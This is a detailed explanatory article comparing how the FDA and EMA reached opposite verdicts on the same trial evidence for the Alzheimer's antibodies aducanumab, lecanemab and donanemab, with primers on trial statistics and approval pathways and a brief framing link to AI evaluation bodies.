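# Divergent FDA and EMA verdicts on the same drug evidence, and what they suggest about AI evaluators

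## How the FDA and the EMA reach a decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then grants or refuses permission to sell them there. A company that wants to sell in both markets usually sends both agencies nearly the same application, based on the same clinical trials. The agencies usually agree, but occasionally one side of the Atlantic approves a drug that the other refuses. These split verdicts are relevant to AI because governments have begun to set up bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test models for dangerous capabilities, and two of those bodies could also disagree about the same model.

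Part of the room for disagreement lies in who decides, and part in what the company has to prove.

### The American route

Teams of FDA physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists review the file. The statisticians normally receive the trial data for each patient and rerun the company's analyses. The agency aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the file, or six if the drug has priority. When an application raises hard questions, officials may call an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who question the company and the staff in public and then vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

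A senior official then signs an approval or sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems preventing approval. The company can resubmit with more data, appeal to more senior officials, or drop the application. Outsiders rarely saw these letters until July 2025, when the FDA began to publish them.

The official who signs a decision can overrule the reviewers, and more senior officials can overrule the signatory, so it matters who holds these posts. They changed hands quickly in 2026. According to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026), the US health department confirmed Michael Davis in September as head of the centre that reviews drugs and Karim Mikhail as head of the centre for biologics, which include vaccines and gene therapies. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner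 would take over as acting commissioner in December from Kyle Diamantas, who had held the post since Marty Makary resigned in May.

### The European route

The EMA's scientific verdict comes from its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), not from a single official. Every member state has a member on the committee, which picks a few more for their expertise. Two members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the assessment. The committee aims for consensus. If it can't reach one, the majority's position becomes the opinion, and members who disagree can put their reasons on record.

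*Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the EU law that still governs the procedure, gives the CHMP 210 days to issue its opinion, or 150 for a medicine of major public-health interest. The clock stops while the company answers questions. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application before the opinion. It must then give its reasons, which the EMA publishes, but no formal refusal follows, so a count of refusals understates how often the committee was heading towards one.

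If the opinion is negative, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to submit its grounds. The committee then has another 60 days, with a different rapporteur in charge. It reviews only the points the company contests, using the evidence it already had. The company may not add new data, but it can argue for a narrower group of patients within the existing data. In the US, by contrast, a company that receives a complete response letter can run another trial and resubmit.

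The CHMP's opinion is advisory, and the European Commission makes the binding decision (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*). The Commission has 15 days to draft its decision, and national governments normally have 22 days to comment. The Commission usually follows the EMA's opinion, and must attach a detailed explanation if its draft departs from it. An approval holds in every member state, though each country decides whether its health system will pay for the drug. A refusal bars the product throughout the Union, and the authorities must publish the reasons. By law, a company with a European approval must also tell the EMA immediately if the authorities of any other country where it sells the drug ban or restrict it. The EMA should therefore learn of a later split, but it has no duty to follow the other country's decision.

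A reform of EU medicines law will change parts of this process, but only from 2028, by the timeline in EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, so it did not affect the drugs in dispute so far. The European Parliament gave the reform final approval in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). It shortens the EMA's assessment from 210 days to 180 and gives patients and health professionals seats on the CHMP, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. The EMA will also go from five scientific committees for human medicines to two, the CHMP and a safety committee.

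### Reading a trial

Both agencies rely mainly on randomised placebo-controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. In the best designs, neither patients nor doctors know who gets which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the drug, so a difference in results that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the drug caused it. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose the primary endpoint, the measurement that will determine whether the trial succeeds. The main trials supporting a company's application are called pivotal trials.

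In a hypothetical trial of a dementia drug, 800 patients take the drug and 800 take a placebo. After 18 months, doctors score everyone on an 18-point severity scale, where higher is worse. The placebo patients have worsened by 1.70 points on average and the treated patients by 1.30, a gap of 0.40. Patients vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so some gap would appear by chance even if the drug did nothing. The typical size of such a chance gap, the standard error, is 2.2 × √(1/800 + 1/800), or 0.11 points. The observed gap is 3.6 times as large. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this big in either direction if the drug had no effect, is about 0.0003.

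By convention, a trial succeeds if this two-sided p-value is below 0.05. The equivalent threshold for a one-sided p-value, which counts only luck in the drug's favour, is 0.025. The invented trial's p-value is well below the threshold, so its result is statistically significant. With 100 patients in each group and the same gap of 0.40, the p-value would rise to about 0.20 and the trial would fail, even though the drug's measured benefit would be the same.

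A p-value can't establish clinical significance, which is whether the gap is large enough to matter to a patient. The company could truthfully announce that its drug slowed decline by 24 percent, since 0.40 is 24 percent of 1.70. A sceptic could answer, just as truthfully, that the benefit was less than half a point on an 18-point scale and that no family would notice. In many disputes between the agencies, nobody questions the arithmetic, and the disagreement is about whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

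Surrogate endpoints and post hoc analyses also come up often. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of how patients feel, function or survive, such as the amount of amyloid plaque on a brain scan in Alzheimer's disease. It is quicker to measure, but its usefulness depends on how closely it is linked to the illness. A post hoc analysis is one devised after seeing the data. If a trial of an ineffective drug fails and its sponsor then tests 20 separate subgroups of patients, the chance that at least one clears the one-sided significance threshold by luck is about 40 percent. A post hoc finding can still be true, and it is often a good reason to run another trial, but its p-value doesn't mean what it would have if the researchers had planned the analysis in advance.

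### What the company must prove

In the United States, a company must supply "substantial evidence" that its drug is effective. Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect the company claims. Safety is a separate requirement under the same section. Article 12 of the European Union's regulation requires the authorities to refuse a medicine if the company has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" its quality, safety or efficacy. The reformed law will make an unfavourable benefit-risk balance a separate ground for refusal, although the CHMP already weighs that balance.

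It is hard to tell from the wording which test is stricter. Both systems put the burden of proof on the company. In the American test, "substantial" describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a drug with a small benefit can pass if its trials are sound. FDA officials must then judge whether that benefit is worth the side effects, as the CHMP must in Europe, and neither law gives a formula for this.

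Article 12 of the European text doesn't specify a number of trials, whereas the American rules on this have changed over time. Congress wrote the effectiveness requirement in 1962, and the consumer group Public Citizen notes that the FDA generally took it to mean at least two successful trials. A second trial makes a false positive much less likely. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of clearing the one-sided significance threshold of 0.025 in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of clearing it in two out of two. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as trials in a related disease or data on how the drug works.

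In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would by default accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which had previously been the exception. Vinay Prasad was then a senior FDA official, and Makary was still commissioner. The law firm Gibson Dunn stresses in *One and Done* that this changed policy but not the statute. The change will probably matter most for common diseases, as the trade journal AJMC observed, because the FDA was already approving drugs for cancer and rare diseases on one trial more often.

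Legal experts told the news site STAT that it was unclear whether the FDA could set the two-trial standard aside altogether. Patricia Zettler, a specialist in FDA law at Ohio State University, said critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often and that its standards were too low. Eva Temkin, an FDA lawyer at the firm Arnold & Porter, thought the law might be flexible enough to allow the change.

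The agency followed in June with a draft guidance and a covering notice, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is stricter than its 2019 predecessor in that it drops a passage on when a single trial could count as equivalent to two, and any company with only one trial must now also provide confirmatory evidence. Overall, though, the draft makes relying on a single trial easier to defend. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The draft does not bind the FDA or anyone else, and both men who announced the policy have since left their posts.

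The draft also makes the p-value threshold more flexible. FDA reviewers could accept a result weaker than 0.025 when there is already good reason to think the drug works, and could find 0.025 too lenient when there is not. Requiring stronger evidence in the second case is statistically sound. Suppose that only one candidate drug in ten works, and that trials detect nine in ten of those that do. Among 1,000 candidates, 90 working drugs will succeed at the 0.025 threshold, and so will about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. If half the candidates work, the share falls below 3 percent. But someone has to estimate the odds before the trial, and two agencies can estimate them differently without either making a mistake.

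The same draft says that a statistically significant result in a large trial may mean little to patients, but that even a small effect can matter when it concerns survival or irreversible harm. The invented dementia trial doesn't fit clearly into either case.

### Approval on early evidence

The US and the EU can each approve a drug for a serious illness before the evidence is complete, and their laws differ more on these early approvals than on ordinary ones.

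The American route is accelerated approval. Under the FDA's definition, it can be based on a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The effect on the surrogate must meet the usual standard of evidence, and FDA officials judge whether the prediction is reasonable. After approval, the company must run a further trial to verify the benefit.

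If the later, confirmatory trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If it fails, or if the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA can withdraw the approval, though many companies give it up first. Withdrawal used to be slow. In December 2022 Congress set out a quicker procedure, in which the company gets notice, a meeting, a written appeal and in some cases an advisory committee. Congress also let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. In January 2025 the agency proposed, in another draft guidance, that a trial should count as under way only if it has a realistic completion date and has begun to enrol patients. The June 2026 draft adds that the FDA prefers clinical endpoints wherever they are feasible, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers wonder whether this means the agency will use accelerated approval less.

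Europe's counterpart is the conditional marketing authorisation, under Article 14-a of the regulation. It covers medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases that meet an unmet need. The Commission can grant one before the data are complete if the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk from the missing data, and if the company is likely to be able to supply those data later. The authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed, and the EMA reviews the company's outstanding obligations annually. Once the company has met them, the Commission can grant a standard authorisation, which is valid for five years and renewable.

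An accelerated approval stands until the company gives it up or the FDA acts to end it, while a conditional authorisation runs out unless the Commission acts to continue it. On paper, that makes the European authorisation easier to end, but the article sets no limit on renewals, and a committee that has supported several may find it awkward to refuse another.

The conditions for using these pathways also differ, which probably matters more for split verdicts. A conditional authorisation requires a favourable benefit-risk balance on existing data, while an accelerated approval can rest on a prediction of benefit. If a drug clears plaque from the brain but has not clearly slowed decline and causes swelling in some patients, FDA officials who trust plaque as a predictor can approve it and wait for the next trial. CHMP members who doubt that clearing plaque slows decline must weigh the swelling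 against very little evidence of benefit.

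## Aducanumab: approved in the US, turned down in the EU

Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to amyloid beta, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and helps the body clear it. The American company Biogen developed it with the Japanese company Eisai and sold it as Aduhelm. The FDA approved it on 7 June 2021, but on 16 December 2021 the CHMP recommended refusing it.

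The two agencies had nearly the same evidence. Biogen completed its application to the FDA on 7 July 2020 and applied to the EMA three months later. Both applications relied on three placebo-controlled trials: the early Study 103, with 197 patients, and the much larger Studies 301 and 302. Biogen had stopped all three in March 2019, so they produced no new patient data between the two decisions. During the American review, Biogen sent the FDA further data and analyses, and the agency moved its deadline from March to June 2021, as NeurologyLive reported. By December the CHMP also knew of a recent, not yet fully investigated death in a later study. The death added to the committee's doubts about safety but had no bearing on the main dispute, which was whether the drug worked.

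### Two identical trials, two results

Biogen ran Studies 301 (ENGAGE) and 302 (EMERGE) with the same design over the same period. Each enrolled about 1,640 people whose brain scans showed amyloid. About four in five had mild cognitive impairment, and the rest were at the later stage of mild dementia. Investigators randomly assigned them to a placebo, a low dose or a high dose for 78 weeks. The primary endpoint was the change in CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of dementia severity on which a higher score is worse.

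Antibodies like aducanumab can cause brain swelling or small bleeds that are visible on scans, called ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities). The risk is higher in people with a gene variant called ApoE ε4, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. Because of this risk, Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight. When about half the patients had enrolled, it raised their target to 10 mg, the dose non-carriers were already getting. Study 301 was further along by then, so fewer of its carriers received a full course at the higher dose.

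In December 2018, when about half the patients had finished the 78 weeks, an independent monitoring committee carried out a planned futility analysis. The analysis pooled the results so far from both trials, assuming the drug would have a similar effect in each, to estimate how likely the trials were to succeed if they ran to the end. The estimate fell below the threshold, the committee recommended stopping the trials, and Biogen stopped them on 21 March 2019.

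Doctors had kept treating and scoring patients in the meantime, without knowing who was on the drug. When Biogen added these extra months of data and analysed each trial separately, the two trials' results no longer agreed. The table gives the differences from placebo at week 78, from the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal Assessment report* (2022). A minus sign on CDR-SB means treated patients declined less. The plaque figures are changes in the strength of the amyloid signal on brain scans of a subset of patients.

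| Difference from placebo | Study 301 | Study 302 |
|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB, low dose | −0.18 (p = 0.23) | −0.26 (p = 0.09) |
| CDR-SB, high dose | +0.03 (p = 0.83) | −0.39 (p = 0.012) |
| Plaque signal, low dose | −0.167 | −0.179 |
| Plaque signal, high dose | −0.232 | −0.278 |

In Study 302, the high dose slowed decline by 22 percent, similar to the result of the invented trial in the previous section. In Study 301, it did not slow decline. For the two trials together, the EMA reported a difference of −0.17 for the high dose, which was not significant (p = 0.1). The low dose did reach significance in the pooled data. This counts against the drug, because a higher dose should do better than a lower one if the drug works.

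Chance could account for the disagreement between the trials. Study 302's p-value implies a standard error of about 0.155 points for its estimate. If Study 301's is similar, the 0.42-point gap between the trials has a standard error of about 0.22. Two trials of a drug with the same true effect in both would then differ by 0.42 points or more about one time in 18, whether the drug was useless or slightly useful.

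Biogen argued instead that Study 301 had by chance included more patients who declined very fast, and had given its patients too little of the drug. A few people in each trial declined by more than eight points. In Study 301, nine of them were on the high dose and four on placebo, compared with five and four in Study 302. The CHMP replied that excluding these patients made little difference, and objected that doing so could bias the comparison because their decline happened after randomisation. The high-dose groups in the two trials had received almost the same total amount of drug on average, 100.4 and 103.3 mg per kilogram.

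To pursue the dosing argument further, FDA reviewers matched patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted doses of 10 mg with similar patients on placebo. In that comparison, the drug slowed decline about equally in both trials. But results still differed between the trials among patients with fewer full doses, and people who get through eight doses without a break are partly those who tolerate the drug well. The CHMP also complained that Biogen had looked hard for reasons why Study 301 failed but had not asked why Study 302 succeeded.

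ARIA could also have biased Study 302's result. It was far more common on the drug than on placebo, and patients who had it often paused treatment and had extra scans, so they and their families could guess that they were getting the real drug. CDR-SB scores depend partly on what family members tell an interviewer. But in the study's high-dose group, patients without ARIA did better against placebo (by 0.62 points) than patients with it (0.09), the reverse of what guessing would produce. Neither the CHMP nor the FDA's neurologists found a systematic bias.

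### The dispute inside the FDA

Two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, met Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, at a conference in Philadelphia and described the new findings. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June 2019. The FDA's neurologists there called Study 302 exceptionally persuasive, provided that the early stop had not distorted it. The two sides agreed to analyse the data together. As part of their *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce released internal FDA papers that document much of what happened next.

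At the June meeting, FDA officials set out the possible outcomes. The drug might be ineffective. Study 302 might justify full approval, with Study 301 either supporting it or understood well enough to be dismissed. The effect on amyloid might justify accelerated approval, or Biogen might have to run another trial. By October 2019, the officials had told the company that the evidence pointed to full approval.

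The FDA's statisticians disagreed. They had helped establish that the early stop did not make the data useless. But when the work moved on to explaining Study 301, the neurologists told them they were no longer needed, according to the statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie. Massie had already argued that the evidence fell short at an internal meeting of statisticians in September 2019, which the neurologists reviewing the drug did not attend. The neurologists expected him to concentrate on Study 302, while his division thought its job was to judge all the evidence. The neurologists said they did not grasp how deep the disagreement went until about ten days before the advisory committee papers were due.

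That committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had given its members a joint briefing document of more than 300 pages, with Massie's dissent in an appendix that began on page 246. Massie had found "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", according to *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease* (Craven, 2021). The FDA asked the members whether it was reasonable to take Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Some objected to considering that trial apart from Study 301. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021), a memo to the committee's chair, attributed the vote largely to the conflict between the two trials.

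In the spring the dispute went to the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior FDA officials, which met on 31 March and 7 April 2021. The statisticians' case went well beyond the fact that one trial had failed:

- Under Study 302's own plan, formal testing should have ended when the low dose failed. The trial's striking results on other scales, such as a 40 percent smaller loss of everyday abilities, could therefore not count as proof.
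- Among patients who enrolled after the dose change, those on the low dose in Study 302 did better than those on the high dose. This undercut the idea that Study 301 had failed for lack of drug.
- Non-carriers of the gene variant had the most exposure to the drug, because they got the full dose throughout, yet they generally benefited less than carriers.
- After the dose change, placebo patients declined faster in Study 302 than in Study 301, which may have made the drug look better there.

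The FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who study how a drug's effect depends on its dose, disagreed. They calculated that results as good as these, across all the doses and scales, were extremely unlikely to be a fluke. The statisticians replied that the pharmacologists had redefined a false positive after the data were in and had left out several ways a useless drug could seem to succeed.

They also argued about the size of the effect. One council member said it looked small, and the neurologists answered that the CDR-SB scale is designed so that any change on it is clinically meaningful. One member said a false positive would be worse than a false negative here, since millions of people might take a drug that did nothing for them and could harm them.

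The council agreed that Study 302 was positive but not robust enough on its own, especially since an identically designed trial had failed. One member thought the evidence met the legal standard, but most thought it did not, and most wanted a third trial.

### Amyloid as a stand-in for benefit

At the council, one senior official had suggested accelerated approval, given how badly patients needed a treatment. Nobody pursued the idea, because it was not in the meeting's papers. Within three weeks, on 26 April 2021, senior officials met Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the FDA's drug centre, to consider accelerated approval of aducanumab based on its effect on amyloid. Cavazzoni supported the plan, as did the heads of the biologics and cancer centres. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, holding that the evidence did not support accelerated approval or any other kind. The FDA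 told Biogen on 28 April that it was considering this route, and announced the approval on 7 June.

The agency had changed its position on amyloid. At the November meeting, Dunn had told the advisers that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". In its 2018 guidance for companies, the agency had found no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit to patients. The FDA did not go back to its advisers with the new question.

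In its defence, the agency told congressional investigators that it had also relied on data from two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of these data did not exist when the advisers met. That is a fair point about donanemab, whose maker, Eli Lilly, first announced results in January 2021, but a summary of the lecanemab trial had been public since 2018.

Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) explained the FDA's reasoning in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, a month after the decision. They accepted the advisers' main conclusion, that the clinical results were not enough on their own to demonstrate a benefit, but thought the evidence strongly suggestive. They argued that Congress had created accelerated approval for just this situation. Alzheimer's is a serious disease, and existing drugs treat only its symptoms. Aducanumab clearly reduced plaque in all three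 trials, and the law requires only that such an effect be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

They gave several reasons for thinking that it was. In the aducanumab trials, greater plaque reduction generally went with slower decline, and FDA pharmacologists found a similar pattern in published data on other antibodies. Earlier antibodies against amyloid had failed to help patients, but Dunn and the others pointed out that those drugs had removed less plaque or none. They also cited what patients and families had told the agency, which was that many would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access, and that brain function lost while waiting for another trial would not come back.

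The weak point in this argument is Study 301. Scans indicated that its high dose removed most of the amount of plaque that Study 302's did, yet patients on that dose declined as fast as those on placebo. Dunn and colleagues answered that further modelling showed a link between exposure to the drug and slower decline in both trials. But the statisticians had found little or no correlation between plaque removal and decline in individual patients, even in Study 302. The pharmacologists replied that patient-level analysis can mislead when the relationship is strong across groups, citing drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm as an example.

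There were few groups, however, and several came from Study 302. The FDA had judged that trial insufficient to show that the drug helped patients, but was now using it as part of the evidence that removing plaque would help them. The evidence from the other antibodies was independent, so it mattered more to the FDA's case than its place in the published explanation suggests.

The approval covered "the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", at any stage, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. After criticism from doctors, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the label, and the agency did so in July, RAPS reported. The FDA also required Biogen to complete a confirmatory trial by August 2029. Cavazzoni, in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, said the agency could take steps to remove the drug if it did not work as intended. But Pink Sheet's *Aducanumab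 Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility* raised doubts about whether such a trial was feasible and called the prospect of a withdrawal daunting.

### The European refusal

Biogen asked the EMA for a narrower approval than the one the FDA had first granted, limited to the early stages of the disease in patients with confirmed amyloid. The CHMP put questions to the company in February and July 2021, and on 29 October it consulted outside neurology experts. They agreed unanimously that two equally powered trials with contradictory results had not robustly shown that the drug worked, and that amyloid was not a validated surrogate and could not take the place of a clinical result. Some thought the amyloid theory might still lead to useful treatments, perhaps earlier in the disease, but even they didn't think aducanumab's trials had shown a benefit.

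The European experts and most of the FDA's own council agreed on the clinical trials. The verdicts diverged over how much weight to give plaque removal. The CHMP treated it only as confirmation that the drug reached its target. Study 103 had suggested that patients who lost more plaque declined less, but the committee found almost no such relationship in the two large trials. Biogen also submitted a comparison across aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab, but the CHMP found most of the correlations weak or moderate. It noted that the company had not searched systematically for studies to include, and that independent researchers had reached different conclusions.

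The CHMP also judged the effect too small to matter even in Study 302. Biogen had designed the trials to detect a difference of 0.5 points, which published research also gives as the smallest clinically meaningful difference. The difference in Study 302 was 0.39. The 0.5 threshold is open to question, because placebo patients in that study worsened by only about 1.75 points in 18 months, so a drug had to prevent more than a quarter of the decline to meet it. Biogen argued that the proportion of decline prevented was a better measure, and that the gap would widen with longer treatment. The committee called this speculative. It had warned Biogen before the trials that 18 months might be too short, and its experts now thought a new trial should last at least three years.

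The agencies also weighed the side effects differently. In the pooled trials, swelling on brain scans (ARIA-E) affected 35 percent of patients on 10 mg, against 2.7 percent on placebo, and small bleeds affected 19 percent, against 6.5 percent. Dunn and colleagues stressed that about three-quarters of patients with ARIA had no symptoms, that only 0.3 percent had symptoms reported as serious, and that the abnormalities resolved in most cases. The European Medicines Agency recorded a similar pattern but, scoring from the scans, found serious swelling in 1 percent of treated patients. The death rate was 0.5 percent on both drug and placebo.

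The CHMP was more worried about how doctors would manage ARIA outside a trial. Patients in the trials had regular MRI scans so doctors could catch ARIA and pause treatment. The outside experts doubted that even highly specialised centres could keep up this monitoring in ordinary practice, and nobody knew much about the long-term effects of repeated swelling. Even a modest risk is hard to justify if the benefit is unproven, so the committee's view of the scans depended partly on its view of the trials.

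The CHMP recommended refusal by consensus because it found that Biogen had not sufficiently demonstrated either safety or efficacy. The European Medicines Agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021) gave the public the same reasons in plainer terms, starting with the lack of an established link between reduced amyloid and clinical improvement. A conditional authorisation was not possible either, because the committee had found the benefit-risk balance negative.

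Biogen requested a re-examination. On 22 April 2022, before the EMA had finished it, the company announced that it was withdrawing the application. The European Commission therefore never issued a refusal, and in law the drug was never authorised in the EU.

### Inquiries, and the end of the drug

Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned over the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it probably the worst approval decision in recent American history. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce opened an investigation. Their staff spent 18 months on it, read more than 500,000 pages of documents, and published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

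The staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. They could not establish the true number because the agency had not kept a full record. At least 66 of the calls and exchanges had no official record beyond scheduling emails. The staff were also troubled by the joint briefing document, a format the FDA had used only nine times before, always for cancer drugs and in cases where its own reviewers agreed. Biogen saw the FDA's responses in draft, and at one point the agency asked the company to take a paragraph that FDA staff had written and move it into Biogen's section.

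The FDA had already examined its own conduct after the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the collaboration had compromised its reviewers' independence. The internal review, dated 30 May 2021, found that the contacts "exceeded the norm in some respects" but were appropriate, given the unusual evidence and the need for a treatment. The review was more critical of how the agency had handled the internal dispute, finding that managers could have taken it to more senior officials before the advisory committee met and that the joint document was the wrong format when the FDA's own reviewers disagreed.

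The Office of Medical Policy, which carried out this review, was not entirely detached, because its director had supported accelerated approval at the April meeting. The office defended the collaboration partly on the ground that Dunn thought Study 302 might be "a home run". The House staff disputed this justification, pointing out that the FDA agreed to work with Biogen before anyone had done the analyses needed to support such a judgement.

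Close contact with Biogen probably helps to explain why the neurologists were so committed to the drug by late 2020. It explains the final decision less well, because senior officials who had not taken part in the working group also backed accelerated approval after the council had heard the statisticians' full case. Some of those involved have continued to defend the decision. Yaning Wang, a clinical pharmacologist on the review team, complained in *An insider's perspective on FDA approval of aducanumab* (2023) that many misconceptions persisted even though the FDA had explained its reasons several times.

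In practice, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, made the decision that mattered most to American patients. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year and expected Medicare to cover more than 85 percent of its target patients. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or pay for it. Biogen earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021 and roughly halved the price from January 2022. The FDA had decided that the evidence justified letting doctors prescribe aducanumab while a further trial went on, but on 7 April 2022 Medicare's administrators ruled that the programme would pay for it only for patients in approved studies.

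A few weeks later Biogen told investors it was dismantling most of the drug's commercial operation. In January 2024 it announced it would stop developing and selling aducanumab, and it ended the confirmatory trial. No completed trial has settled whether Study 301 or Study 302 gave the more accurate result.

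## Lecanemab and donanemab: refused, then approved for fewer patients

Two more antibodies against amyloid followed aducanumab. Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, and donanemab, which Eli Lilly sells as Kisunla, each beat placebo in a large trial that ran its full course, so neither had aducanumab's main weakness. Regulators still had to judge whether a small benefit justified the swelling and bleeding in the brain that such drugs cause. The FDA thought it did, and approved both for people with early Alzheimer's disease whatever their genes. The CHMP first refused both, then backed them only for people with no more than one copy of the ApoE ε4 gene variant.

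For each drug, both agencies relied on the same main trial, but the EMA decided later and so had more evidence. Eisai applied to the EMA for lecanemab on 9 January 2023, according to the EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024). The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval that month for its effect on plaque, and full approval in July 2023 after reviewing the main trial. The CHMP gave its first opinion on 25 July 2024, when American doctors had been prescribing the drug for more than a year. Lilly applied to the EMA for donanemab in July 2023. The FDA approved it in July 2024, and the CHMP refused it on 27 March 2025. By then the CHMP also had some results from the main trial's extension and from a separate trial of a gentler dosing schedule.

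### One trial of lecanemab, two verdicts

Clarity AD, the main lecanemab trial, gave infusions of lecanemab or placebo to 1,795 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia whose brains showed amyloid plaque. After 18 months, CDR-SB scores had worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo (EMA, 2024), so decline was 0.45 points, or 27 percent, smaller on the drug. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.39 points in aducanumab's one successful trial, but slightly smaller than the 0.5 points that the CHMP had treated as the smallest meaningful difference when it assessed aducanumab.

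Brain scans showed swelling (ARIA-E) in 12.6 percent of patients on lecanemab and small bleeds (ARIA-H) in 16.9 percent. Most had no symptoms, but a few had serious events.

The FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about ARIA and the higher risk of it in people with two copies of ApoE ε4. It left the decision about treatment to doctors and patients.

In July 2024 the CHMP concluded that lecanemab slowed decline too little to make up for the risk of serious side effects. Regulators in Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had already joined the FDA in approving the drug, according to Citeline's *EU Blow For Alzheimer's Drug Leqembi; Eisai To Appeal*. Unlike in the aducanumab case, the committee accepted that the drug had some effect, and the EMA recorded that efficacy in itself was not among the grounds for refusal. When Eisai asked for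 a re-examination, most of its arguments therefore concerned ARIA. It argued that the trial had described ARIA well, that doctors could identify the patients most at risk, and that severe symptoms were rare. It also offered to exclude the patients at highest risk.

### What leaving out two-copy carriers does to the sums

People inherit one copy of the ApoE gene from each parent, so a person can have two copies of the ε4 variant, one or none. In Clarity AD, 274 of the 1,795 patients had two copies. Eisai gave the committee new analyses of the trial that excluded these patients.

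Among the remaining 1,521 patients, 8.9 percent of those on lecanemab had swelling, compared with 12.6 percent in the full trial. For small bleeds, the rates were 12.9 and 16.9 percent. The EMA's public summary doesn't give the rates for people with two copies, but they can be estimated by assuming the drug group had the same genetic mix as the whole trial. Of every 1,000 treated patients, about 847 would have no more than one copy, and 8.9 percent of them, or 75, would have swelling. The total for all 1,000 is 126, so the other 153 patients would account for 51 cases, a rate of about 33 percent. The same calculation for small bleeds gives about 39 percent.

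People with two copies of ApoE4 made up 15 percent of the trial but about 40 percent of the swelling cases. Excluding them lowers the average risk by more than a quarter, though it doesn't make lecanemab safer for any individual patient. The CHMP's July 2024 refusal denied the drug to the lower-risk majority partly because of the harm to this minority. In November, the committee weighed the benefits and risks for the majority alone.

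The measured benefit also rose when the two-copy carriers were excluded. CDR-SB scores in the remaining patients worsened by 1.22 points on lecanemab and 1.75 on placebo, a difference of 0.53. For the average to move that far, the two-copy carriers must have shown almost no benefit. But there were only about 137 of them in each group. If their scores varied as much as those in the first section's invented trial, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the standard error of their result would be about 0.27 points. Their true benefit could easily have matched everyone else's, and the CHMP sensibly described the benefit without them as in line with the full trial's rather than larger.

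If both changes are taken at face value, treating 100 people in the full trial population prevents 45 points of decline on the dementia scale and produces about 13 cases of swelling. Treating 100 people with no more than one copy of the ApoE4 gene prevents 53 points and produces about 9 cases. The committee published no such ratio, and it would be crude, since points of decline and cases of swelling on a scan aren't directly comparable. A good share of the ratio's improvement also depends on the gain in benefit, which is doubtful.

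Post hoc subgroups deserve suspicion, but this one deserves less than usual because Eisai removed patients who did badly on safety rather than picking out those who happened to do well. Other trials support its reason for removing them, since ARIA rates also rise with the number of ε4 copies in people on aducanumab and donanemab. The gap between ARIA rates of 9 and 33 percent is also far too big to be chance in a trial of this size.

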